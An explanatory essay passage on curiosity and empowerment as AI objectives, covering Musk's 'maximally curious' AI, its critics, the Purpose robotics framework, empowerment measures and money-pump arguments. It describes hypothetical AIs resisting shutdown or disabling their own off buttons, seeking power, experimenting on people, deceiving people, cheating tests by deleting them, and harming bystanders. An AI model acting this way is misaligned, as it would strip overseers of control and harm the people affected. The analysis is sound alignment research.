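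Learning progress is hard to measure, though. Elmoznino and colleagues computed it with a sequence model that learns from the examples in its input without changing its weights. They prove that when each observation depends on the one before, as for a robot walking through a house, no reward computed from a finite number of the model's predictions will match the true information gain in every environment. A powerful curious AI would therefore probably maximize an approximation, and might behave strangely where the approximation is poor.

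Neither formula accounts for what the agent is looking at. Aubret and colleagues cite Oudeyer and Kaplan's definition of an intrinsically motivating activity as one whose interest depends mainly on comparing information, regardless of what the information means. An agent that learned as much from a house fire as from a fireworks display would get the same reward for both.

### Musk's argument

In an online talk in July 2023, Musk said that the safest AI would be maximally curious and truth-seeking because, to a superintelligence, "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity" (Shin, 2023, *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I*). He thought that all the other planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system combined were probably less interesting than people.

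Musk gave a fuller version in February 2026, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. xAI's stated mission is to understand the universe. Musk argues that an AI with this aim has to be curious and exist, so it will want intelligence to survive and spread, and will also want to see what becomes of humanity. Killing everyone would free up material for only a tiny number of extra, very similar robots, and the AI would lose whatever it could have learned by watching people. Musk said these were "only probabilities", and that he didn't expect people to stay in control of something vastly more intelligent than they are.

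In an October 2026 interview with his biographer Walter Isaacson, he again named truth-seeking and curiosity as the most important principles for making AI safe, according to a Chinese translation, 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026). In the same translation, he compared people's future position to that of chimpanzees in a nature reserve. In a podcast released on December 1, which 虎嗅网 also translated, he suggested that an AI could aim to maximize humanity's overall freedom of action. This proposal is closer to empowerment than to curiosity because it refers to people directly.

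Curiosity would give an AI a reason to leave people alone, which Yudkowsky and Soares say it would need even if it had to give up very little to do so. Curiosity would also prevent the original paperclip catastrophe, since an agent has almost nothing to learn from its trillionth paperclip. The second room ran out of information because it always looked the same, but human societies keep producing new languages, inventions and quarrels. They could therefore be open-ended in the sense that Hughes and colleagues define, in that they keep producing surprises an observer can learn from.

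Musk also preferred curiosity to programming an AI with morality because someone would have to decide whose morality to use. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, sympathizes with this in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). But he argues that a maximally curious AI wouldn't be safe, and that nobody knows how to make one.

### Why interest may not protect people

Alexander points out that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and that this is usually bad for the flies. A curious AI might find human suffering more interesting than human happiness, or it might find both interesting and make half the population suffer to compare them with the other half. Even if it started by making everyone happy, it could lose interest once it knew what happy people were like. Scientists have sometimes built colonies of contented rats to see what would happen, and once they found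 out, they went back to experiments such as timing how long rats struggle before they drown.

The two curiosity formulas make this problem worse. An agent rewarded for learning progress can tell people from noise, but it loses interest in them as it comes to understand them, just as it left the second room. An agent rewarded for surprise might stay interested in people as long as they remained unpredictable, but it would be at least as interested in random noise on the television.

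Musk could reply that an AI would never finish understanding people, because they keep changing. But that would protect people only if the AI also learned more from them than it could by using the same resources in another way, as Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*. Musk compares people with rocks and with identical robots, but a maximizer would compare them with everything else it could make, including robots that were all different if it wanted variety. Suppose an AI would learn 1 bit an hour by letting a town live as it likes, and 3 bits an hour by running experiments on the townspeople. A maximally curious AI would run the experiments, even though it would find the town interesting either way.

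Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar argument in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, another page of their online supplement. They expect that a superintelligence would be lethal if it cared about truth above everything else, because keeping people happy, healthy and free isn't an efficient way to discover truths. Alexander predicts that a maximally curious AI would scan everyone, destroy the originals and run mostly crude simulations. It would eventually lose interest in those too and take the Earth apart to build a particle accelerator.

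The details of this prediction are guesswork. A simulation is useful only if the AI already knows enough to make it accurate, and real people would be the best check on its accuracy. An AI may also be able to learn some things only from people who live freely, much as biologists study wild animals because captive ones behave differently. That would give it a reason to leave some people alone, but a few villages might be enough. Musk's argument gives a reason to think a curious AI is less likely than a paperclip maximizer to cause total extinction. It doesn't show that most people would survive, or that the survivors would have good lives.

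Mowshowitz also separates two aims that Musk treats as one. An AI that wants to see interesting things might have a use for an unpredictable humanity, but one that wants to understand the universe might prefer a simpler universe. It could most easily answer the question of where humanity is going if humanity had no future, and it could improve its predictions by getting rid of whatever is hard to predict. A reward for learning progress gives an agent less reason to do this than a reward for accurate predictions, because an agent in an empty universe has nothing left to learn. The choice of reward formula could therefore matter a great deal, and "maximally curious" doesn't specify one.

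A curious AI would still have the instrumental reasons Omohundro described for preserving itself and acquiring resources. Musk himself says that an AI has to exist to understand the universe, which gives it a reason to resist being switched off. It would also have reason to acquire telescopes, computers and energy. Boredom wouldn't necessarily weaken these reasons, because an AI that lost interest in one subject would still expect to need resources for the next.

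### Truth about physics and honesty with people

Musk also thinks an AI has to seek the truth, because a rocket designed on false assumptions will blow up. Patel objected that Soviet and Nazi scientists discovered new physics too. Someone can be rigorous about physics and still be a person nobody would want to see become more powerful. Musk answered that scientists there were stuck in a system they didn't necessarily believe in, and cited the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun. That may excuse some of them, but it doesn't answer the objection, since their physics worked whatever they thought of the regime.

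The two also discussed AIs that cheat in training, for instance by deleting a test instead of passing it. Musk said reality is the best check, because nobody can fool physics. Patel replied that an AI could be right about physics and still lie to people about what it had done. A working engine might also contain a part whose purpose its designers don't understand. Testing the engine would show that the AI knew how to build it, but not that the AI had been honest about it.

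Musk fears that people will force AIs to lie. He cites HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which has to take astronauts to a monolith without letting them know about it and concludes that it should deliver them dead. For Musk, the lesson is that nobody should make an AI lie. Mowshowitz thinks the story shows instead that an AI can follow its instructions without doing what anyone wanted. A perfectly truthful HAL could make the same mistake given the same instructions.

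### Whether anyone could install curiosity

Alexander's second objection is about training. Suppose xAI rewards an AI whenever it does something that looks curious, and the AI goes on to discover Mayan cities in Guatemala and send probes to the moons of Neptune. It passes every test, but several different aims would explain this behavior:

- It may want to know the position of every atom in the solar system. It could then destroy the solar system, because an empty one is easy to know completely.
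- It may be curious only about things that already exist. It could then forbid people to have children, who would only make things more complicated.
- It may measure interest by complexity. Random noise is more complex than people by some definitions, so it could replace people with noise.

The last case repeats the noisy television problem, except that the AI builds the television itself. All three aims are hypothetical, but the underlying problem is real, as when the CoinRun agent learned to go right instead of finding the coin. A researcher can also write a curiosity formula directly into the training program, as Elmoznino and colleagues did. People then don't have to judge what looks curious, but, as with any reward, the trained agent may end up pursuing something else.

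Yudkowsky and Soares think events have already confirmed this. After xAI instructed its chatbot Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. Musk complained that changing the instructions wasn't enough, because the problems lay deeper in the model. The episode is good evidence that xAI had poor control over Grok, but weak evidence about curious AI, because telling a chatbot to be blunt is different from rewarding it for curiosity, and too much curiosity isn't what makes a chatbot too eager to please its users.

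Musk accepts some of this. He told Patel that developers need tools for looking inside a model and tracing a mistake or an attempt at deception back to the stage of training that caused it. He also said several times that trying to give an AI good values is better than not trying. That's true if the alternative is to build the same AI with no values in mind, but Alexander offers another alternative, an AI that follows orders. Musk could order it to be curious and order it to stop if it began dissecting people, but he couldn't take back the decision to build an AI that is simply curious.

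Alexander expects curiosity to be harder to install than other goals in practice, though not in principle. Companies get a lot of practice with AIs that follow orders, because customers want them for office work. They would get less with a maximally curious AI, which might not finish the accounts. Researchers also hope to use AIs to help make later AIs safe, but a curious AI might prefer to study insects. It might also find making later AIs dangerous as interesting as making them safe. However, Alexander's advice depends on AIs that reliably follow orders, and he says nobody knew how to build those either.

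### Adding kindness

Alexander would welcome an AI that wanted to understand the universe, as long as that wasn't the whole plan for making it safe. Hewson (2024), in *We Urgently Need Intrinsically Kind Machines*, suggests that it should also want to be kind. He warns that a purely curious AI might explore dangerous or unethical subjects just because they were new to it, so he would add a second intrinsic reward, equal to the reward the AI expects another person to receive.

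In a conversation, Hewson's algorithm swaps the names of the two speakers, so that the model scores the exchange as if it were the other person. This assumes that other people want the same things as the model, which Hewson admits is far from true. A model with a curiosity reward would presumably try to be kind by giving people things to be curious about. For example, it might offer a puzzle to someone who had just lost a parent. The method also ignores third parties, so the model could be kind to a user by helping to hurt someone else. Hewson reports no experiments, so it is unclear whether even the simple version works.

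### Giving a curious robot a purpose

Roboticists face a more practical version of the problem. They want robots that can learn new skills in people's homes without a list of tasks, and many roboticists use intrinsic rewards to get the robots to explore. But a robot that explores whatever it finds interesting may learn a little about many things but nothing its owner needs. It may also explore things it should leave alone. If it has learned all it can about the hallway and then finds a visitor's bag there, full of objects it has never seen, either curiosity formula would reward it for searching the bag.

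Some of these researchers call this the autonomy-alignment problem: how can a robot decide for itself what to learn and still serve people's aims and respect their values? Their answer is the Purpose framework, which Alejandro Romero and Richard Duro helped to develop. It has three levels:

1. A *purpose* is what people want the robot to learn, do or avoid, wherever it happens to be. Leaving other people's belongings alone is an example.
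2. A *desire* is the robot's own general representation of something to seek or avoid. Designers build in some desires, called needs, such as keeping the battery charged or exploring. The robot acquires others, called missions, from people's purposes.
3. A *goal* is a desirable state of a particular place. In the hallway, it might be that the visitor's bag stays shut. In an office, it might be that a colleague's drawer does.

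Dividing the problem this way makes it easier to see what went wrong. If the robot searches the bag, it may have misunderstood the purpose, perhaps by concluding that only locked things are private. It may have understood the purpose but failed to recognize a backpack as somebody's bag. It may have recognized the bag and searched it anyway out of curiosity. Or it may have meant only to move the bag and clumsily spilled it. Each mistake needs a different fix, but from a single curiosity reward the designers would learn only that the robot had found something new.

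The third mistake is closest to the danger in Musk's plan. In one hypothetical scenario for the framework, a user wants a robot to visit people during the day but finds that it also visits them at night. The user adds a penalty of 10 points for night visits and a reward of 1 point for recharging at night. A robot that does both in one trip scores −9, which should deter it. But if it could also earn 12 points by learning something new in the bedroom, it would still go in. The framework therefore also allows a strict order of priority, in which a robot must fully satisfy its safety desires before any others influence what it does.

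The user in the scenario also notices the night visits only after they happen. Discovering missing rules this way is reasonable for a household robot, because the worst result is a bad night's sleep, but it would be a poor approach for a superintelligence.

Romero and Duro have now tested parts of the framework with Diana Cerdas-Vargas. In the system that Cerdas-Vargas, Romero and Duro (2026) describe in *From Language to Drives*, one language model discusses a request with the user until the user agrees that it has understood. A second divides the request into missions, and a third writes a formula for each mission, called a drive, that measures how far the robot is from completing it. For example, if the red apple should be on the right half of a table, which runs from 0 to 1, the drive is:

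max(0, 0.5 − x_red)

When the apple is at 0.2, the drive is 0.3, and it falls to zero once the apple reaches the middle. The robot still has to discover how to reduce the drive.

The team wrote 45 vague requests, 15 for each of three tasks, such as asking the robot to put the apples "where they belong". They compared the system's interpretation of each request with a precise description of the task. Showing the system a picture helped, but only conversation with the user brought its interpretation reliably close to the description. The conversation took an average of 3 rounds with a picture and 4.5 without, and sometimes as many as 11. Even then, the drives were wrong in 6 of 15 attempts at the hardest task, stacking cylinders by size, mostly because the request was still ambiguous.

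The system produced essentially the same drives every time when a request was clear, but often produced different ones when it was ambiguous. This could be useful for safety, because a robot could generate several sets of drives and ask another question if they differed. Robots in this system also have a built-in drive to seek clarification, which is something like curiosity about what people want.

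The team also ran the whole system on a robot, which had to put a red cylinder in a box and press a green button whenever the cylinder was out of reach. Over ten runs of 50 trials each, it consistently succeeded in three or four steps, close to the minimum possible.

These tests show that people can direct an open-ended learner toward simple tasks, but not that it would respect a limit that conflicted with its curiosity. Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues didn't give it anything like a visitor's bag. The framework also relies on people being able to add and change purposes. A robot sorting apples has no reason to resist this, but a more capable one might realize that a new purpose would stop it from learning something, and try to prevent the change.

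## Empowerment in place of a goal

A curious agent loses interest in a place once it has nothing left to learn there. Empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's actions can influence what it later observes, gives the agent something to seek even then. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced the measure in 2005. According to *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014), one aim of the measure was to find what very different drives have in common. People save money, look after their health and try to become gang leaders, and all of these give them more control over what happens to them.

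An AI that maximized its own empowerment would seek power for its own sake. But some researchers want to build AIs that maximize people's empowerment instead. Such an AI might be able to help people without having to know what they want.

### Measuring influence in bits

Empowerment is a channel capacity, the quantity engineers use to describe how much information a telephone line can carry. The agent's actions are the messages that go in, and its later observations are what comes out:

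Empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S), where I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

A is the agent's next action or series of actions, S is what it observes afterward, and H is entropy, the uncertainty in bits. H(S) is how uncertain the result is before we know what the agent will do, and H(S | A) is how uncertain it remains once we do. The difference is how much uncertainty we remove by knowing the agent's action. To find the maximum, we consider every probability distribution p(a) over the agent's actions and keep the highest result. Empowerment therefore measures what an agent could do, which may be very different from what it does.

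For example, someone with a working light switch has 1 bit of empowerment over the light. If the light flickers at random whatever they do, they have 0 bits, and if it responds correctly to the switch nine times out of ten, they have about 0.53. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, explains that the formula combines the variety of possible results with the agent's control over them. The flickering light varies, but the person can't control it. An agent that seeks empowerment therefore has no interest in the noisy television that holds the attention of some curious agents, unless it can control what the television shows.

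When nothing happens at random, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different results the agent can reach. Suppose a robot on a large grid can move one cell north, south, east or west at each step, or stay put. In two steps, a robot in the open can reach 13 cells: its own, the four next to it, and eight that are two moves away. Its empowerment is log₂ 13, or 3.70 bits. From a corner it can reach only 6 cells, which gives it 2.58 bits. A robot that is switched off stays in its cell, so its empowerment is log₂ 1, or 0 bits.

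### A survival drive with no further goal

A robot that maximizes its own empowerment will leave the corner and resist shutdown. The further ahead it looks, the more empowerment it would lose by being shut down. In ten steps it could reach 221 cells, which gives it 7.79 bits of empowerment, and shutdown would reduce that to zero.

A machine that maximized its own empowerment would not need a further reason to stay on, unlike Omohundro's chess robot. A paperclip maximizer would accept shutdown if its owner replaced it with a machine that made more paperclips, but an empowerment maximizer would refuse because it would lose its own influence, however much its replacement had.

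Salge and colleagues tested empowerment on simulated agents in a block world inspired by the game *Minecraft*. The agents had no task, but they rearranged the blocks, and agents with different bodies left different structures. When the team added hazards, an agent dealt with them in ways that kept it alive and gave it access to more of the world, even though it was not rewarded for surviving. These agents had a perfect model of a very simple world, so the experiment is weak evidence of how well a real robot would pursue empowerment, but it shows that the measure can produce a survival drive.

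The measure also counts every result the agent can tell apart, even when the differences are trivial. Thorstad's objection to counting states was that a sensible agent would see seven ways of counting sheep as much the same, but an empowerment maximizer would count them separately. It might prefer a large enough Dreamland to the real world. People might be able to keep it busy with a board of a hundred switches that it could set in a single move, which would give it 100 bits of empowerment. But it would still stop anyone from unplugging the board, and it would try to get a bigger one.

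### Options for an agent that doesn't know its future goals

An agent can also want options even if it isn't rewarded for having them. In the earlier example with four end states, a single random value between 0 and 1 averaged 0.5, while the best of three averaged 0.75. An agent that cared about its future goals but didn't know them yet would therefore always keep its options open.

In general, the best of n such results is worth n/(n + 1) on average. On the grid, this grows much more slowly than empowerment:

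| Position | Cells within reach | Empowerment in bits | Average value of the best cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched off | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| In a corner | 6 | 2.58 | 0.86 |
| In the open | 13 | 3.70 | 0.93 |
| With a fast vehicle | 1,000 | 9.97 | 0.999 |

The vehicle adds more than 6 bits of empowerment but only 0.07 of value. An agent that keeps options open just in case would soon have enough of them, and even a mild dislike of stealing could stop it from taking the vehicle. An empowerment maximizer would keep going. But the biggest gain in value comes from avoiding shutdown, which is worth 0.36 even to a robot stuck in a corner, so an agent with modest ambitions might still resist the off switch quite strongly. (These figures depend on the values having an upper limit. If some results might be enormously valuable, extra options would remain worth having.)

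### Power as an end in itself

Turner's theorem treats power as a means to reward. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (Hayashi and Takahashi, 2025) argues that power-seeking can also be intrinsic, because an ideal agent would be driven to increase its control even without an immediate gain in reward.

Their ideal agent is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could describe, gives more weight to those that fit its experience, and searches every possible series of actions for the one with the highest expected reward. No real computer could do this. Self-AIXI, which other researchers introduced in 2023, replaces the search with learning. It predicts its own future behavior, estimates how much reward each action would bring if it then behaved as predicted, and takes the action with the highest estimate.

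Hayashi and Takahashi add a penalty for the difference between the behavior that Self-AIXI predicts and the best possible behavior. They then show that a common approximation of empowerment has two parts:

Approximate empowerment = I − D

Here I is the true empowerment and D is the same difference in behavior. As Self-AIXI learns, D falls to zero, which raises the approximation. The paper concludes that an ideal agent maximizes empowerment.

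This conclusion seems too strong. When D reaches zero, the approximation equals the true empowerment, but the true empowerment may be very low. Suppose the agent gets its highest reward for walking into a closet that locks behind it. Self-AIXI would learn to walk in, since in the long run it earns as much reward as AIXI. D would then be zero, but the agent would have almost no influence over anything.

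Hayashi and Takahashi also give a less formal argument, in which an agent can enter either of two regions that offer the same short-term reward, but one would give it more possible actions. An agent that considers only this reward might have no preference, but one that seeks empowerment prefers the region with more actions. A farsighted reward maximizer would probably prefer it too, because some of those actions might lead to more reward later. But if that region always gave slightly less reward, the reward maximizer would leave and an agent with a strong enough drive for empowerment would stay. This difference matters for safety because people might be able to stop the reward maximizer from seeking power by making sure that power doesn't increase its reward.

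Intrinsic power-seeking is therefore a risk in agents whose designers reward them for empowerment, as some researchers do to encourage exploration. Hayashi and Takahashi don't show that every ideal agent would have this drive. They report no experiments, and they assume unlimited computing power and an agent whose hypotheses include the true environment. They also warn that the same concern applies to an AI scientist that pursues the truth purely out of curiosity, which is close to what Musk wants to build.

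### Empowering people

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) traces the idea of empowering people to a 2017 proposal by Christoph Salge and Daniel Polani. Under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, robots must not harm people, must obey them, and must protect themselves. Salge and Polani suggested replacing these laws with three rules of thumb based on empowerment, one of which is to keep the person's empowerment high. A robot can't apply Asimov's laws unless it knows what "harm" means, but it could estimate a person's empowerment from a model of how the world works. A broken leg or a locked door would usually reduce that empowerment.

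Such a robot wouldn't have to guess what the person wants, either. If it clears boxes away from a door, the person can go through or stay where they are.

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, developed a version that works in more complicated settings. They measure "effective empowerment", which is how much the person's actual choices influence what happens later. They leave out the maximum in Klyubin's formula, so options that the person never uses don't count. They also prove that, if the assistant looks far enough ahead:

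√(effective empowerment) ≤ (β/e) · (the person's average reward)

β is how reliably the person picks better actions over worse ones, and e is about 2.718. High effective empowerment therefore guarantees the person a certain average reward. But the proof assumes that people's wishes are spread evenly over all possible states of the world. In reality hardly anyone cares about most of those states, such as the exact position of each crumb on the floor, so the guarantee may not hold for real people.

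They tested the method on simulated people. In one test, a person crossed a grid toward a goal while the assistant moved obstacles. With two obstacles, the method did about as well as an older approximation of empowerment. With more obstacles, it did much better than the older method, which did worse than an assistant that moved at random. In another test, the assistant played the cooking game *Overcooked* with a program trained to imitate human players. In a cramped kitchen, the team scored 91 with the new assistant, 69 with a random one, and 39 with one that tried to infer what the cook wanted. Apparently, acting on a wrong guess about what someone wants can be worse than not guessing. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the new assistant waited for the cook to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another to the same pot, although a different pot was nearly full.

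*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) reports a test in which eighteen people wrote code with two assistants without knowing which was which. Participants said they preferred the one trained for empowerment 78% of the time. It made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 from the other assistant, and participants accepted 8.08% of them instead of 6.18%. They therefore preferred the assistant that helped them less, with roughly 17 accepted suggestions per person compared with 21. It had learned to complete code only while it was confident about what the user would type next, and it left the real decisions to the user. This is good evidence that people like such an assistant, but completing a line of code gives it few opportunities to do harm.

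Raising people's empowerment can also conflict with what they want. Myers and colleagues point out that a couple who have a child will have fewer vacation options, and nobody wants an assistant that tries to prevent this. People often want options so that they can eventually give most of them up. Malicious users could also make the same algorithm disempower their political opponents just by reversing a sign.

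### Options that nobody wants

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe an assistant that maximizes a person's empowerment and leaves them with nothing they want. The person has four possible goals and three steps in which to reach one. A useful assistant makes all four available, so the person can go to any one of them at any step, or to none, which makes 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 possible histories, or 3.70 bits. Another assistant blocks all four goals and offers a board of seven switches that control nothing. At each step the person can flip one switch or leave the board alone, which makes 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. An assistant that maximizes empowerment will therefore block the goals and offer the board.

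Effective empowerment would avoid this mistake if the person ignored the switches, but it may not detect a different one. Suppose somebody rewires a car so that it turns right when the driver turns the wheel left. The driver's actions influence the car as much as ever, but the car goes the wrong way. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a similar result for a measure of how much an observer could learn about a person's goal from what happens. If every attempt to reach one goal achieves a different goal instead, the measure stays the same even though the person never gets what they wanted.

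Jobst Heitzig, one of the three, had already proposed an alternative with Ram Potham. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, measure how many goals a person could achieve:

Power = log₂ Σ V(g)²

V(g) is the probability that the person would reach goal g if they tried, and the sum covers all the goals they might have. The useful assistant gives the person 2 bits, because all four probabilities are 1. With the board, all four are 0, which gives the worst possible score. Squaring the probabilities favors reliable options. Someone who can choose between two certain results has 1 bit of power, while someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, each with two different possible results, can reach any of the four results with probability 1/2 and has log₂(4 × 1/4) = 0 bits.

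This measure also allows for human mistakes. A robot that maximized ordinary empowerment would offer people as many options as possible, but Heitzig and Potham's robot would stop when more options made it too hard to pick the right one. If someone is ten times as likely to choose the option they want as any particular other one, the robot would offer about nine options. That still seems like too many, since the person would choose the one they want only 56% of the time.

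In one experiment, a simulated person was behind a locked door that only the robot could open. The robot didn't know where the person wanted to go, and it was rewarded only for increasing the person's power. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way. This is encouraging, but opening a door helps with almost any goal, and the experiment didn't include a choice that would help with some goals and prevent others.

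The measure still depends on what counts as a goal. If every pattern of the seven switches counted, the person could reach 64 patterns in three steps, and the useless board would be worth 6 bits. Someone has to decide that people don't care about patterns of switches, which brings back part of the problem empowerment was supposed to avoid. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that a robot could exploit the choice of goals, and don't claim any of the measures they compare is a safe objective by itself.

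They also compared the measures on 50,000 randomly generated situations, in groups of 50. The situation with the most empowerment was also the one that would reveal the most about the person's goal in only 58% of the groups. These simulations didn't include useless switches or swapped goals, and the measures would probably agree less often in settings that did.

### Helping one person at another's expense

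An assistant that empowers its user may disempower someone else. A manager's scheduling assistant, for example, might keep reserving the best meeting rooms, leaving none for the rest of the team. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues tested this in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025), using small grids with a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander each walked toward a goal, which moved to a new cell whenever they reached it. The assistant moved boxes that could block their way.

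They generated 400 random layouts of 25 cells each and divided them equally among four kinds of assistant with different abilities. In each layout they trained one assistant to maximize the user's effective empowerment and another to infer the user's goal and help with it. They counted the bystander as disempowered if the bystander had less effective empowerment over three steps than with an assistant that acted at random. The table shows how often this happened.

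| What the assistant could do | Maximizing the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The range of 27% to 96% therefore covers both types of assistant, and the worst result came from the one that inferred goals. Yang and colleagues suggest that this assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference and used freezing to stop them. The assistant that maximized empowerment already assumed that the bystander would move at random, so it had less reason to use freezing. If this is right, the empowerment assistant was less harmful partly because of how the team programmed it to model the bystander, and a different model might have given a worse result.

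The assistants harmed the bystander in several ways. One that could push boxes but not pull them ended up standing on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode. Another used boxes to make a narrow passage and then blocked it. In one layout the bystander began trapped in a corner, and the assistant left them there because freeing them would not have helped the user.

These percentages don't measure how much influence the bystanders lost. They are also harder to interpret because the random assistant used for comparison may free a trapped bystander by accident as it moves boxes. But the experiment does show that an assistant can disempower people without aiming to, simply because its objective doesn't include them.

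Yang and colleagues also tried adding the bystander's empowerment to the user's and maximizing the total. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new objective increased the bystander's empowerment 52% of the time and made no significant difference otherwise. The user reached fewer goals as a result. This objective would also be hard to use in a crowd, because the assistant would need to know what actions were available to every person.

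### Sharing power fairly

Adding up empowerment doesn't protect people who have very little of it. If the user has 4 bits and the bystander has none, the total is the same as if each had 2. Musk's suggestion that an AI should maximize humanity's overall freedom of action has the same problem if "overall" means a total. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a different way to combine people's power:

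Combined power = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ · I)

I is one person's power in bits, measured much as before, and the sum covers everyone. ξ is a positive number that sets how heavily the objective penalizes inequality. With ξ = 1, giving 2 bits to each of two people scores 1, and giving 4 bits to one and none to the other scores about −0.09. A robot with this objective would have a strong reason to free the bystander in the corner.

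Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from conditions they think a fair objective should meet. For example, it shouldn't matter which person has which amount of power, and moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one should count as an improvement. They also want to protect a person's last bit of power, such as a final choice between two options. They prove that taking away this last bit can't be offset by any increase in the power of k other people who also have 1 bit each, as long as k is at most 2^ξ − 1.

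With ξ = 1, this protects a person against the interests of only one other. Suppose three people have 1 bit each, for a combined score of −0.58. Taking away one person's last choice and raising the other two to 10 bits would increase the score to almost 0, so the robot would do this. To protect one person against the interests of eight billion others, ξ would have to be about 33. The robot would then give almost no weight to anyone except the people with the least power, and might take a great deal from everyone else to help them slightly. Heitzig and Potham accept that their dislike of inequality may look extreme, but defend it on the grounds that everyone has some minimal rights.

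They expect such a robot to tend to follow social norms, commit itself in advance to responding to people's orders in certain ways, and check orders that might be mistakes. In one of their models, a person presses the wrong button 10% of the time and each step of delay reduces the value of success by 1%. Asking for confirmation once raises the person's ability to get what they want from 0.89 to 0.96, and asking a second time lowers it slightly because of the delay.

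Other likely habits are more worrying. The robot might deceive people about each other if doing so gave those people more power. For example, it might tell each of two distrustful neighbors that the other had already agreed to share a well. It might also gain more power than the people it was helping, perhaps by making scientific discoveries that only it could understand. The fairness formula wouldn't prevent this, because it compares people only with each other. So far, these predictions all rest on mathematical arguments about very simple situations and, in some cases, informal reasoning.

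### The robot's own off switch

Heitzig and Potham also consider a robot that can disable its own pause and destroy buttons. A working button gives people another option, which is a reason to leave it working. But if the robot is helping them, they lose power whenever it stops. In most versions of the model, the robot leaves the pause button working and disables the destroy button, because destroying the robot would disempower people permanently. But it disables the pause button too if people are too likely to use it or if the robot's help is valuable enough.

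So the more useful the robot becomes, the more reason it has to stop people from switching it off. It would do this for their benefit, unlike a robot that maximizes its own empowerment. Heitzig and Potham say it is unclear whether this is undesirable, since the robot resists only when doing so increases people's power by the robot's measure. But the measure might leave out something important, or the robot might be wrong about how people behave. To limit such mistakes, Heitzig and Potham have the robot favor actions with higher scores without always choosing the highest. This makes it less likely to push a flawed measure to an extreme, but it might still have disabled the buttons by the time people noticed the flaw.

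## Whether a capable system would acquire a fixed goal anyway

An AI that maximizes curiosity or empowerment always follows the same formula. Goertzel and Weinbaum hope instead for an AI whose aims change as it develops. But if such an AI turned into a maximizer once it became capable enough, its safety would be temporary, and nobody would have chosen its final goal. Defenders of the classic argument expect this change partly because other agents could exploit an AI with inconsistent aims. They also think that an AI with a goal has a reason to keep it, and competition between AIs might also favor maximizers.

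### The money pump

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. It owns A and has $100. A trader offers it C in exchange for A and $1, and the agent accepts because it prefers C to A. The trader then offers B for C, and then A for B, each time for another $1.

| Trade | The agent gives | The agent gets | Money left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and $1 | C | $99 |
| 2 | C and $1 | B | $98 |
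| 3 | B and $1 | A | $97 |

The agent has paid $3 for something it already owned. If the trader keeps going, the agent will have A and only $1 left after 99 trades. Philosophers call this a money pump.

An agent that plans ahead can avoid this simple version. If it knows that the trader will make only these three offers, it can foresee that accepting B would lead it to accept A. It prefers C to A, so it makes the first trade and stops, having paid $1 for something it likes better. *Money-Pump Arguments* sets a stricter test: in some possible situation, the agent must end up paying for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance what choices it would face. Philosophers have designed more elaborate pumps that pass this test.

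Changing preferences can cost an agent money too. If it prefers A on weekdays and B at weekends, and pays $1 for each swap, it loses $2 a week. But an agent that comes to prefer B permanently pays only once. The money pump therefore works repeatedly only on an agent whose preferences cycle, and Weinbaum and Veitas expect an open-ended intelligence to develop rather than cycle.

### From money pumps to maximizers

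Coherence arguments use such cases to predict how an advanced AI will behave. They rely on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which shows that an agent chooses as if it were maximizing the expected utility of some function exactly when its preferences meet four conditions:

1. Completeness: given any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
2. Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
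3. Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it will swap B for a gamble between A and C when the chance of A is high enough, but not when the chance is too low.
4. Independence: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble with some chance of A to the same gamble with B in A's place.

The argument's next premises are that others could exploit an agent that violated any of these conditions, and that a highly capable AI wouldn't leave itself open to exploitation. Its conclusion is that a highly capable AI would behave like an expected utility maximizer. Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* begins by asking why an AI would care about a formula just because it is popular with academics. According to the coherence argument, an AI that ignored the formula would lose things it wanted.

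Both additions have weaknesses. Nobody has found a money pump for continuity. An agent that violates it might pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some terrible outcome, and also pay a penny to avoid a one-in-a-billion risk. That looks odd, but the agent reduces its risk each time it pays, so it has no guaranteed loss.

A capable AI also only needs to be safe from the traders it is likely to meet. People have many inconsistent preferences, and salesmen exploit some of them, but people still landed on the Moon. Finding and removing every inconsistency would take effort that an AI could use for something more useful. The agent in the example could keep its circular preferences and stop trading once it noticed it had lost $3.

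### Whether the prediction has any content

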